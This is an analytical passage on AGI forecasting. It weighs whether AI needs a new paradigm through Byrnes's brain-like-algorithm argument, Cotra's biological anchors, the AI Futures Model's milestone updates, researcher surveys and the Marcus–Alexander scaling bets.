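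The delay also depends on how different the new idea is from current methods. OpenAI announced o3 only three months after o1, because reasoning training could use existing networks, chips and software. A new architecture might run badly on chips designed for transformers, and engineers would have to relearn tricks that took them years to find. Steven Byrnes, who made the argument about the Atari program, answers that much of the infrastructure is general-purpose. Engineers developed cloud computing tools before language models existed, and those tools later made the models easier to train. People already use JAX, a programming library popular in deep learning, for calculations that don't involve neural networks.

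The next landmark may also exist already, because people recognize most landmarks only in hindsight. The transformer appeared in 2017 as a design for machine translation, and few people would have ranked it with deep learning then. LeCun's JEPA and Google's Nested Learning are published candidates, though nobody can yet say whether either is a landmark. If one is, the only remaining wait is for people to put it to use.

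### Could an obscure paper lead to AGI in seven years?

In October 2025 Byrnes argued about this with an essayist who put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%. The essayist expected researchers to find a better paradigm eventually, but thought it extremely unlikely that it could go from conception to working AGI within seven years.

Byrnes used language models to show how far a paradigm can get in seven years. In 2018 they were the subject of one or two papers, and the best AI systems could not pass an eighth-grade science test. Seven years later there were some 40,000 papers about them, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and the models could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes thought almost anyone in 2018 would have called a forecast of this progress absurd. He doesn't expect language models to become AGI. He suggested starting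 from something like even odds for the next paradigm.

The essayist answered that language models were an awkward example, since after seven years they were still not AGI. Most people who expected them to become AGI soon thought it would take another two to seven years, or nine to fourteen in total. The essayist also cited the inventors of rival approaches. In 2024 LeCun said his plan, published in 2022, would need "at least a decade and probably much more". Sutton, who also published a research plan in 2022, gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030. The essayist considered even these dates ambitions rather than forecasts.

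These are good reasons to think seven years would be fast, but they don't support odds of less than one in a thousand. LeCun and Sutton were estimating how long their own research would take with the resources of the time. Sutton's 25% is also 250 times the essayist's figure, though for a somewhat different goal. When Byrnes asked where the confidence came from, the essayist said it was an intuition from watching progress in AI. The essayist also cited the philosopher David Deutsch's view that nobody can predict the content of future science without first discovering it. If that is right, it counts as much against confidently ruling out a breakthrough within seven years as against confidently predicting one.

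The essayist's estimate of below 0.1% requires several things to be very unlikely at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the right idea arrives soon enough to leave four years for development, and a 5% chance that four years is enough. Both numbers are pessimistic, yet together they give 0.5%, five times the essayist's limit, even before adding any chance that the current approach succeeds. The essayist's definition of AGI is demanding, since it requires AI to match people in reliability, creativity and the number of examples it needs. This justifies a lower number than most forecasters would give. But some of the evidence is already out of date. The essayist cited AI scores of under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and early the next year Claude Opus 4.6 scored around 70%.

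Byrnes's even odds are also a rough estimate. Language models are one of the fastest-growing technologies in history, and he chose them because they succeeded. A fair estimate would also include the ideas that looked promising in a few papers and then led to nothing. His example shows that seven years can be enough for enormous progress, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### A brain in a box

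Byrnes expects the change to be even more sudden. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a small group building a superintelligence, meaning an AI that reasons much better and faster than people in nearly every field, on a handful of chips and with almost no warning. He doubts this will happen before mid-2030 and usually says "probably 5 to 25 years".

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building the brain and the rest of the body have to fit into roughly 25,000 genes. Yet people with the same basic brain design that evolved on the African savannah invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple learning method exists that nobody has found yet. He guesses that it could train a human-level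 AI on a single gaming graphics card.

He also thinks people would notice this method only when it was nearly finished. Language models became useful early because they could imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch, much as the game program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, and few people would pay attention until it could do something language models can't. From that point, he estimates that reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. On this view, nobody could forecast the breakthrough by extending the trend in benchmark scores, because the method would have almost no effect on those scores until the end.

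Byrnes argued that nobody has found such a valuable method yet because some ideas are hard to find. He compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He also doubted that language models would find the method, and expected them to help only as search engines and programming libraries do. The AI-written proofs of autumn 2026 are some evidence against that, although a proof is much easier to check than a new way of learning.

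The most detailed reply in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* came from a critic who argued that weaker versions of the new method would come first. Researchers would combine them with language models and run them on huge computers long before the method was efficient enough to run on a gaming graphics card, so the transition would look like existing trends speeding up. The critic also noted that a simple idea can take a long time to develop. The core of a modern language model could be explained in thirty pages, but getting the details right took many years.

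The critic also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. Going from a skilled human level at Go to far beyond the best human probably takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. At the 2026 growth rate of the world's AI computing capacity, a developer who had to wait for new chips would need about three to five years to get that increase. A developer whose method needed very little computing would not have to wait, because existing data centers could supply the increase. The critic's objection therefore depends on whether the first working version needs a lot of computing, which is the point in dispute.

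Another participant drew the opposite lesson from evolution. Evolution proceeds in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's method might consist of something like 20 separate innovations. Researchers could find a few, get a mediocre AI, and then spend years on the rest. Byrnes answered that the mediocre AI would do nothing that language models couldn't already do, so the outside world would still see a sudden jump. His answer is consistent, but it makes the theory very hard to test in advance, because he predicts a long period with no visible progress.

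One critic gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. The critic gave about a 10% chance that a new idea would bring two years' worth of progress at once before AI could fully automate AI research. The critic also thought the huge investment in AI before AGI was evidence for gradual change, by odds of roughly two to one. That evidence is far from decisive, since it would move someone who started at 50% on a sudden breakthrough down to 33%.

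### Combining the uncertainties

Somebody who is unsure whether AI needs a new idea can still make a forecast. Let q be the probability that the current approach is enough. The chance of AGI by a given date is then

P = q × P(by that date if the current approach is enough) + (1 − q) × P(by that date if a new idea is needed)

For example, suppose there is a 60% chance of AGI within five years if the current approach is enough. Suppose also that if AI needs a new idea, developing it would take two years. The idea would then have to arrive within three years, which has a 25% chance under Lindy's law. Somebody who doubts the current approach and sets q at 0.3 gets an overall chance of AGI within five years of 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 25%, or about 36%. Somebody more confident in the current approach, with q at 0.7, gets about 50%. The 60% is only an illustration, and the table keeps it fixed while changing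 the assumptions about the new idea.

| If AI needs a new idea | Chance within 5 years in that case | Overall, q = 0.3 | Overall, q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law, no delay before use | 36% | 43% | 53% |
| Lindy's law, two-year delay | 25% | 36% | 50% |
| Constant rate, two-year delay | 14% | 28% | 46% |
| Five-year delay, idea not yet found | About 0% | 18% | 42% |

For the doubter, the delay before use matters at least as much as the rate of discovery. Lengthening the delay from two years to five halves the overall forecast, from 36% to 18%, even if the idea is on its way. These figures assume that one idea as large as the transformer would be enough, so anyone who thinks AI is missing several should use a lower number in the second column.

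Moving q from 0.3 to 0.7 is a large change of opinion about whether AI needs a breakthrough, but it raises the forecast in the second row by only 14 percentage points because the forecasts for the two cases are only 35 points apart. Alexander's main point is that people can disagree completely about whether AI needs a new idea and still make similar forecasts if the idea would come quickly. The value of q matters far more if the idea would take decades.

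The two chances are also connected. AI systems that can almost do open-ended work without a new idea would greatly help the search for one, so a forecaster who raises the first chance usually has some reason to raise the second.

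## What do forecasting models and expert surveys assume about breakthroughs?

Most published forecasts of AGI do not separate the two cases in that formula. Their assumptions about new ideas are often hidden in a number that seems to be about something else, such as how much computing a brain does or how much of a programmer's work AI could take over.

### Cotra's estimate from brains and evolution

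In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to forecast when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computing the methods of 2020 would need to match the brain. According to Epoch AI's summary, one reason to focus on computing was that many of the designs behind deep learning's successes were decades old and had needed faster computers to succeed.

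Most of her estimates had this form:

training computation = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the system performs per subjective second, which is the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. Cotra's central figure was 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for AI designs in 2020 being less efficient than the brain. H, the horizon, is roughly how many subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the system helped. N is the number of trials of that length the system needs, which grows with its number of weights.

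Cotra was least sure about the horizon, H. A customer service agent's reply can often be judged within seconds, but it may take years to tell whether a decision about a company's strategy was right. Suppose the system needs 3 × 10¹⁴ trials, about one for each weight in her central estimate. Training would then take about 10³² operations with a horizon of 30 seconds, and about 10³⁸ with a horizon of one year. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10²³.

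She divided her probability among six comparisons, called anchors, and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Central estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Neural network judged within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
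| Medium horizon | Neural network judged within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Neural network judged over up to about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra then estimated when developers could afford this much computing. She expected better methods to halve the amount needed every two to three years, and the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years. She capped spending on a training run at 1% of the largest economy's annual output. These assumptions gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

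The steady halving covers small improvements in methods. Cotra distinguished these from "breakthrough" progress, which would make an impossibly large training run feasible, and she mostly left such progress out of her odds. She therefore thought her odds were too low for distant dates, by which time researchers would probably have found other routes. She thought they were too high for near dates because of unforeseen obstacles.

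So in Cotra's framework, a breakthrough matters mainly because it could make AI arrive sooner. For example, if someone found the brain-like learning method that Byrnes expects, the computing required might fall from the medium-horizon estimate to the lifetime estimate, which is about three million times lower. LeCun and Marcus think no amount of computing is enough without the new idea. Cotra came closest to their view when she set aside a 10% probability that all her anchors were too low.

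### Was she wrong about ideas or about speed?

By February 2026, Scott Alexander thought Cotra's median of 2050 was much too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, he traces the error mainly to the growth rate of effective compute, which is the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the computing, effective compute triples. Cotra's assumptions implied growth of 3.6-fold a year, but later data from Epoch AI put it at 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from methods, whose efficiency had grown about threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold.

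The medium-horizon estimate is about 300 billion times the computing that GPT-3 took. Closing that gap would take about 21 years, until 2041, at 3.6-fold growth a year, or about 11 years, until 2031, at 10.7-fold growth.

Cotra relied on a study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed to match a program from 2012 halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because it was a harder and vaguer target, and wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the forecast. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the gains.

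Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had raised a different objection. He expected a paradigm change that no trend in efficiency would capture. Alexander concludes that no such change had happened by 2026, and that the reasoning training of 2024 was too small to count. Three months later he included that training in his list of landmark discoveries, so even one careful writer can count it both ways. He does credit Yudkowsky with a good argument for expecting AI before the 2050s, which is that either deep learning would succeed early or the people looking for something better would find it first.

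One reader of the retrospective suspected that if Cotra had used a faster rate of progress, she would have adjusted some other number to keep her predicted date respectable. Alexander doubted it, because she had hardly any other research on the rate to choose from.

A bigger weakness of the retrospective is that AGI had not arrived, so Alexander could only compare the forecast with other people's current forecasts. These mostly ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and he noted that later dates now came from people who expect the current approach to fail. But those people would say that Cotra's thresholds were wrong. The data on effective compute are good evidence that developers will reach her thresholds earlier than she expected, but they cannot show what a system trained with that much compute will be able to do.

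### How the AI Futures Model sets its threshold

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, depicts AI companies automating their own research. It started from the view that AI needed more training rather than a new idea. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, a coauthor, recalls what lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought when they began. To Kokotajlo, AI systems already seemed very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and developers mainly needed to train them for those.

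The group replaced the calculations behind the scenario in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a simulation in which effective compute grows, AI gets better, and better AI speeds up the growth of effective compute. Three of its milestones matter most here:

- An Automated Coder is good enough at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
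- A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher's "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

The simulation requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder would take. At first the group based this estimate on METR's time horizons, extending the trend until it reached the length of task that an Automated Coder should be able to complete. Nobody knows what that length is. Kokotajlo asked whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. If horizons keep doubling roughly every four months, as they have for recent models, the trend would reach 100 years only about three and a half years after it reached one month.

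In August 2026 the group added two other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, U the uplift at which the milestone arrives, and D the time in which the excess doubles, the wait is

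t = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses were u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5 months, which give about 21 months, or May 2028. METR had measured today's uplift, u, at between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thought these figures too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date only to spring 2029, and starting from 1.04 delays it only to spring 2030.

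The other method uses revenue. AI Futures Project found that the leading developer's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each forecaster guessed how much revenue a company would have when it achieved an Automated Coder, and the simulation calculated when the company's models would reach the index score matching that revenue.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. A skeptic could reply that the agreement is weak evidence, since the same few people chose the numbers for all three and acknowledged that they might have been biased toward their existing views. All three methods could also fail to detect that current systems lack a necessary ability. If that ability matters only for the last part of the job, time horizons, uplift and revenue could all keep growing until programmers have handed over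 everything else.

### Where a missing idea would show up

A missing idea would limit uplift, because the work that AI cannot speed up limits the overall gain. If 10% of programmers' work needs an ability that AI lacks, uplift cannot exceed 10, half of Kokotajlo's 20, however fast it is growing today.

The simulation rules this out by assumption. It uses an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do, and the group set the curve to level off above 100%. A curve that leveled off at exactly 100% would never quite reach it, so people would keep some important tasks forever, which the group considers unrealistic. The group's view seems reasonable for the very long run, but a curve that paused at 90% until somebody had a new idea would also reach 100% eventually, perhaps many years later.

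Effective compute similarly assumes that every advance in methods is equivalent to some amount of extra computing. This works well for a more efficient version of attention, but less well for an advance that adds an ability the old design couldn't gain with any amount of computing. The group wrote in August that the idea that one number determines what an AI can do seemed "increasingly fraught".

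The forecasters allow for such problems mostly by adjusting the simulation's results by hand. In December, Eli Lifland moved the median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown flaws in the simulation and possible data shortages. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would not arrive by 2085. Kokotajlo considered including an annual probability that a new paradigm would change the slope of the trend, which would have made the assumption about breakthroughs explicit.

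Kokotajlo wrote that he was "very unimpressed" by most arguments about the limits of the current paradigm, because AI had overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. He found the limits in continual learning and data efficiency plausible, and said he would not be surprised if AI had covered only a small part of the distance to human level in either. But he doubted that AI needed to reach human level in them to automate AI research. He thought companies could train on far more varied tasks, collect lessons from all their agents at work, update the weights regularly and give agents large sets of files to work from. He expected the missing paradigm shifts to follow soon after research sped up.

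In this argument, the breakthrough comes after research is automated, so the argument depends on whether today's kind of AI can acquire research taste. The evidence from summer 2026 is mixed. The agents in the CRUX test had poor research judgment. But Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. Both results could be right, since CRUX graded whole papers on open questions.

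### How the dates moved

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the newspapers had compared 2027, the year he once thought most likely, with a median from the new simulation, which in some cases was based on Lifland's numbers. The group's records show a smaller change in its medians for AGI, defined as a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035.

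The new simulation put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had, mostly because the group had changed how it modeled AI's help with research. Doubts about the current approach had little to do with the delay. The old calculation had not accounted for improvements getting harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated the help from AI systems that could not yet fully automate coding. The new calculation also included researchers' need for computing power to run experiments.

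Medians for an Automated Coder then moved earlier through 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | New simulation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons grew faster than expected |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added as methods |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for the April change. New models had kept to the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

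The August change was smaller. Apart from the new methods, Kokotajlo took into account that events were moving at about three quarters of the pace in *AI 2027*. From then on, the group's forecasts also assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down.

On November 10, after METR estimated faster progress at Anthropic, Kokotajlo and his co-authors all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

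According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's August version of the simulation had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as 1.7-fold by November, the figure in METR's report. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched this figure, and in those the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May. Simpler extrapolations of research taste, automation levels and employees' reports gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

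Filtering the futures this way makes sense if the simulation is basically right and only its settings were off, but it can mislead if the speed-up had a cause the simulation leaves out, such as a one-time jump from Anthropic's larger models. The forecasters called their analysis of what had gone wrong "highly preliminary" and reached no firm conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, despite his doubts about AI's ability to learn on the job.

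Between December and August, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder about two years earlier. He was responding to faster progress in coding, although nobody had shown in that time that AI doesn't need a breakthrough. Faster coding progress matters much more if the current approach can automate AI research than if it can't.

A forecast can also treat a breakthrough as a reason to expect AI sooner, as Ryan Greenblatt's does in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He extended a trend in which time horizons doubled every 170 days and projected that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability about four years later. He thought that automating all of AI research before 2028 would most likely require a break in that trend, such as one caused by a major new idea.

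### What surveys ask

Surveys of researchers address breakthroughs more directly. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report that included a survey with 475 respondents. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI.

This is good evidence that, in early 2025, doubts about scaling went far beyond a few well-known critics. But the question was about a method, so the answers give little information about dates. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach. Somebody who considered reasoning training a new idea could have answered "unlikely" and expected another such idea within a year. The survey also predates the large gains of 2026 on freelance projects and Chollet's games, so the same people might answer differently now.

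Surveys that ask for dates are very sensitive to wording. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. The two descriptions are so similar that the 69-year gap probably reflects how little most respondents had thought about the question. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a combination of forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold that put the median date for AGI at 2030.

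Epoch AI reports that in another survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025 than other respondents did. If the two groups disagreed only about whether AI needs a breakthrough, they could have predicted the same scores, since a model can do well on benchmarks without one. At least part of their disagreement seems to be about how fast ordinary progress will be.

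### Why AGI could be near even if scaling is not enough

The heads of AI companies know more than outsiders about their unreleased models, but they also have to raise money, which is a reason for some caution about their forecasts. In November 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in Cambridge that AGI would need "another breakthrough" beyond large language models. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI. OpenAI had introduced its reasoning models between the two statements, so Altman may have thought the breakthrough had arrived. If so, he still believed that language models alone would not have been enough.

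Dario Amodei still holds his 2017 hypothesis about scaling, and Anthropic predicted in 2025 that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. In late 2025, Greenblatt gave that prediction a roughly 6% chance of coming true in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that AGI might still need one or two breakthroughs, and gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade. The mixture formula shows that these views are consistent if he expects researchers to find those breakthroughs within a few years. Kokotajlo can hold both views for a different reason, since he expects AI to automate research first and then help find whatever is missing.

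A forecaster can also think that AI needs no new idea and still expect AGI to be far away. Cotra assumed in her 2020 forecast that existing methods would probably be enough, and her median was 30 years away. In January 2026 Kokotajlo thought AI might well lack two important abilities, but his median for AGI was less than five years away. They disagreed far more about the speed of progress than about the need for a breakthrough.

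## Have predictions that scaling would close the gap come true?

Several well-known forecasts about the speed of AI progress have reached their deadlines. Optimists expected larger models and ordinary improvements to fix the faults that critics blamed on a missing idea.

### Do silly mistakes show that an idea is missing?

In January 2020 Gary Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 got wrong. When he wrote that he had put two trophies on a table and then added another, the model gave the total as five. Marcus thought such failures showed it was "time to consider investing in different approaches". GPT-3 got many of the prompts right later that year, so Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis found new ones that it got wrong. For example, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" to continue a story in which a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry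 juice and drinks it.

In June 2022 Scott Alexander tried the prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. He reported in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that it got right between five and seven of the nine prompts GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half of the six the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander saw a cycle in which a critic finds a task that supposedly requires real understanding, a bigger model does it a year or two later, and the critic moves on to a slightly harder task. But he didn't think this proved Marcus wrong, because a programmer could fix any particular complaint about ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, without making it intelligent.

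Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that newer models were more likely to get any one prompt right but still lacked a model of the world. He cared about the general kinds of failure, such as errors about physical objects, and thought all of them remained. Davis also pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts that the older version got wrong, so the retest couldn't reveal any that the newer version had started to get wrong.

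That flaw can make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 20 prompts right. It will fail about ten, and if someone retries just those ten, it will get about five right. When Davis ran the full set of questions he and Marcus had used on GPT-3, he found a much smaller improvement than Alexander had, and some answers were worse.

Alexander's next essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, compared the size of the models with that of the human brain. GPT-2 had about a billion weights and GPT-3 about 100 billion. For the brain he used 100 trillion, a figure he called irresponsible. By that count, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller, and GPT-3 reasoned noticeably better. He couldn't see how their mistakes showed that an even larger model would fail. He also put Marcus's questions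 to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Nobody thinks five-year-olds reason worse than adults because they are missing a part of the brain.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats a silly mistake as proof of a missing idea, but it doesn't show that scaling will work. Telling the two explanations apart would require new prompts of the same difficulty for each generation of models. The error rate should keep falling toward zero if size is the problem, and level off if an idea is missing. Neither man ran such a test. A later post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reports that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed, but a published problem may end up in a later model's training data.

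Alexander gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without another paradigm shift, allowing for additions such as sensors and longer context windows. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, gave a 90% chance that AI needs a shift and an 80% chance that it needs explicit symbols. He offered to bet on both.

Those bets will be hard to settle even after AGI arrives, because people may still disagree about what counts as a paradigm shift. Marcus said it would be a paradigm shift if developers made the language model one component of a larger system that could read and write symbolic statements in a memory. The agents of 2026 come close to that description, but Alexander might call these additions ordinary.

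### The bet on image generators

Alexander had already made a more precise bet, for $100, with a reader called Vitor. In June 2022 image generators were bad at compositionality, or combining the parts of a description correctly. When Alexander asked OpenAI's DALL·E 2 for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. He wrote that "a slightly better language model would solve most of" these problems and that he expected them to go away "with a few months of future research". Vitor thought a real solution would require an internal model of the world.

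Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On June 1, 2025, they would give the best available image generator five prompts and have it draw ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was right in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle disagreements. The prompts asked for these scenes:

1. In stained glass, a woman stands in a library, and the raven on her shoulder has a key in its mouth.
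2. In an oil painting, a factory worker looks at a cat that has a top hat on.
3. In digital art, a child crosses a desert on a llama whose tail has a bell on it.
4. In a 3D picture set in space, an astronaut holds a fox, and the fox wears lipstick.
5. In pixel art, a farmer holds a red basketball inside a cathedral.

Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had succeeded with the cat, the llama and the basketball, though robots replaced the people because Imagen refused to draw people. Many readers disagreed, and the data-labeling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to judge the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The workers split evenly over whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Alexander agreed to wait longer before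 settling the bet.

| Date | Image generator | Prompts met | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

Other people were also too optimistic about the date. The forecasting site Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% that an image generator would satisfy Surge AI's founder by the end of 2023, and none did. By December 2024, Imagen 3 had come close. Alexander judged that it met three of the five prompts, and a reader's post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, counted four. In June 2025,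 GPT-4o met all five on the first try.

It's unclear how much of this came from scale. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) calls GPT-4o's image generation a new approach and says it is built into the model itself, so it can use everything the model knows. According to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*, the new generator is autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. DALL·E used diffusion, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture.

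The change of design probably didn't decide the bet, though. Google's Parti was already autoregressive in 2022, when it satisfied only two prompts (it got a third right in its eleventh picture, but only the first ten counted). Imagen 3, which still used diffusion, probably met the target six months before GPT-4o did. Both designs improved a great deal in under three years, partly because of better training data, such as the much more detailed captions OpenAI used for DALL·E 3.

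So Alexander was right that fixing these mistakes didn't require a fundamentally new idea, but the improvement took at least two and a half years, not the "few months" he predicted.

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but not that AI had "mastered" compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Marcus found half a dozen new failures in less than an hour. GPT-4o failed in all four attempts to draw a row of five characters that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. Marcus predicted that such examples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

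GPT-4o's success doesn't seem to come from training on the bet's prompts. Marcus himself found that it could draw a new scene about as complicated as the ones in the bet, in which a scientist in a nightclub held a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top of it. It failed on longer prompts, including one of Alexander's that asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a set headline and a raven holding a key. Alexander compares the model to a person trying to remember long instructions after hearing them once. He expects it to improve when it can draw one part at a time and check each part against the prompt.

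Marcus's prediction has a year left. In June 2025 he reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 had failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut, one of his favorite tests. Ten months later Willison shared a ChatGPT Images 2.0 picture of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican on a bicycle. One picture that somebody chose to post is weak evidence, but image generators may be able to handle Marcus's current prompts by the end of 2027.

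### Kokotajlo's story about 2026

The image bet was about one skill, but in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo tried to forecast the whole field. His *What 2026 looks like* (2021) is a story with an entry for each year. He wrote a plausible 2022, then wrote 2023 as if those events had happened, and continued this way to 2026.

Kokotajlo expected progress to take more than larger models. In his story, companies mostly stop building larger models in 2024 and refine the ones they have. By 2025, "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore", and researchers instead let models run longer before answering, using what he called bureaucracies, in which several models or prompts share the work. In 2026, AI assistants become useful for serious economic tasks.

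OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and agents that check and delegate work are now common, so this was a good forecast. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of his predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 completely right, nine partly right and seven wrong. Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were completely right, compared with seven of the sixteen for 2024, but the reviewer still judged his forecast of the overall pace of progress accurate.

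Kokotajlo discussed his mistakes with Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected developers to create agents by training language models on games, above all Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. Developers instead used practice environments for coding, mathematics and web research. He had also expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did, and AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political territories. He said he was somewhat lucky to get the exact years right.

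His 2026 entry was right about programming but is only partly right about other work, since the best agent still fails at most freelance projects. People remember this essay because it held up, so its record is a poor guide to how accurate such forecasts usually are.

### AI 2027 grades itself

Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), contained more numbers and many checkable predictions for 2025. The group graded these in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026).

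For each measure, the group compared the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. Suppose a score had only reached the scenario's August 2025 level by December. Starting from April, it would have made four months of progress in eight months, a pace of 50%. The average pace across categories such as revenue and benchmarks was between 58% and 66%, depending on the method, which the group summarized as roughly 65%.

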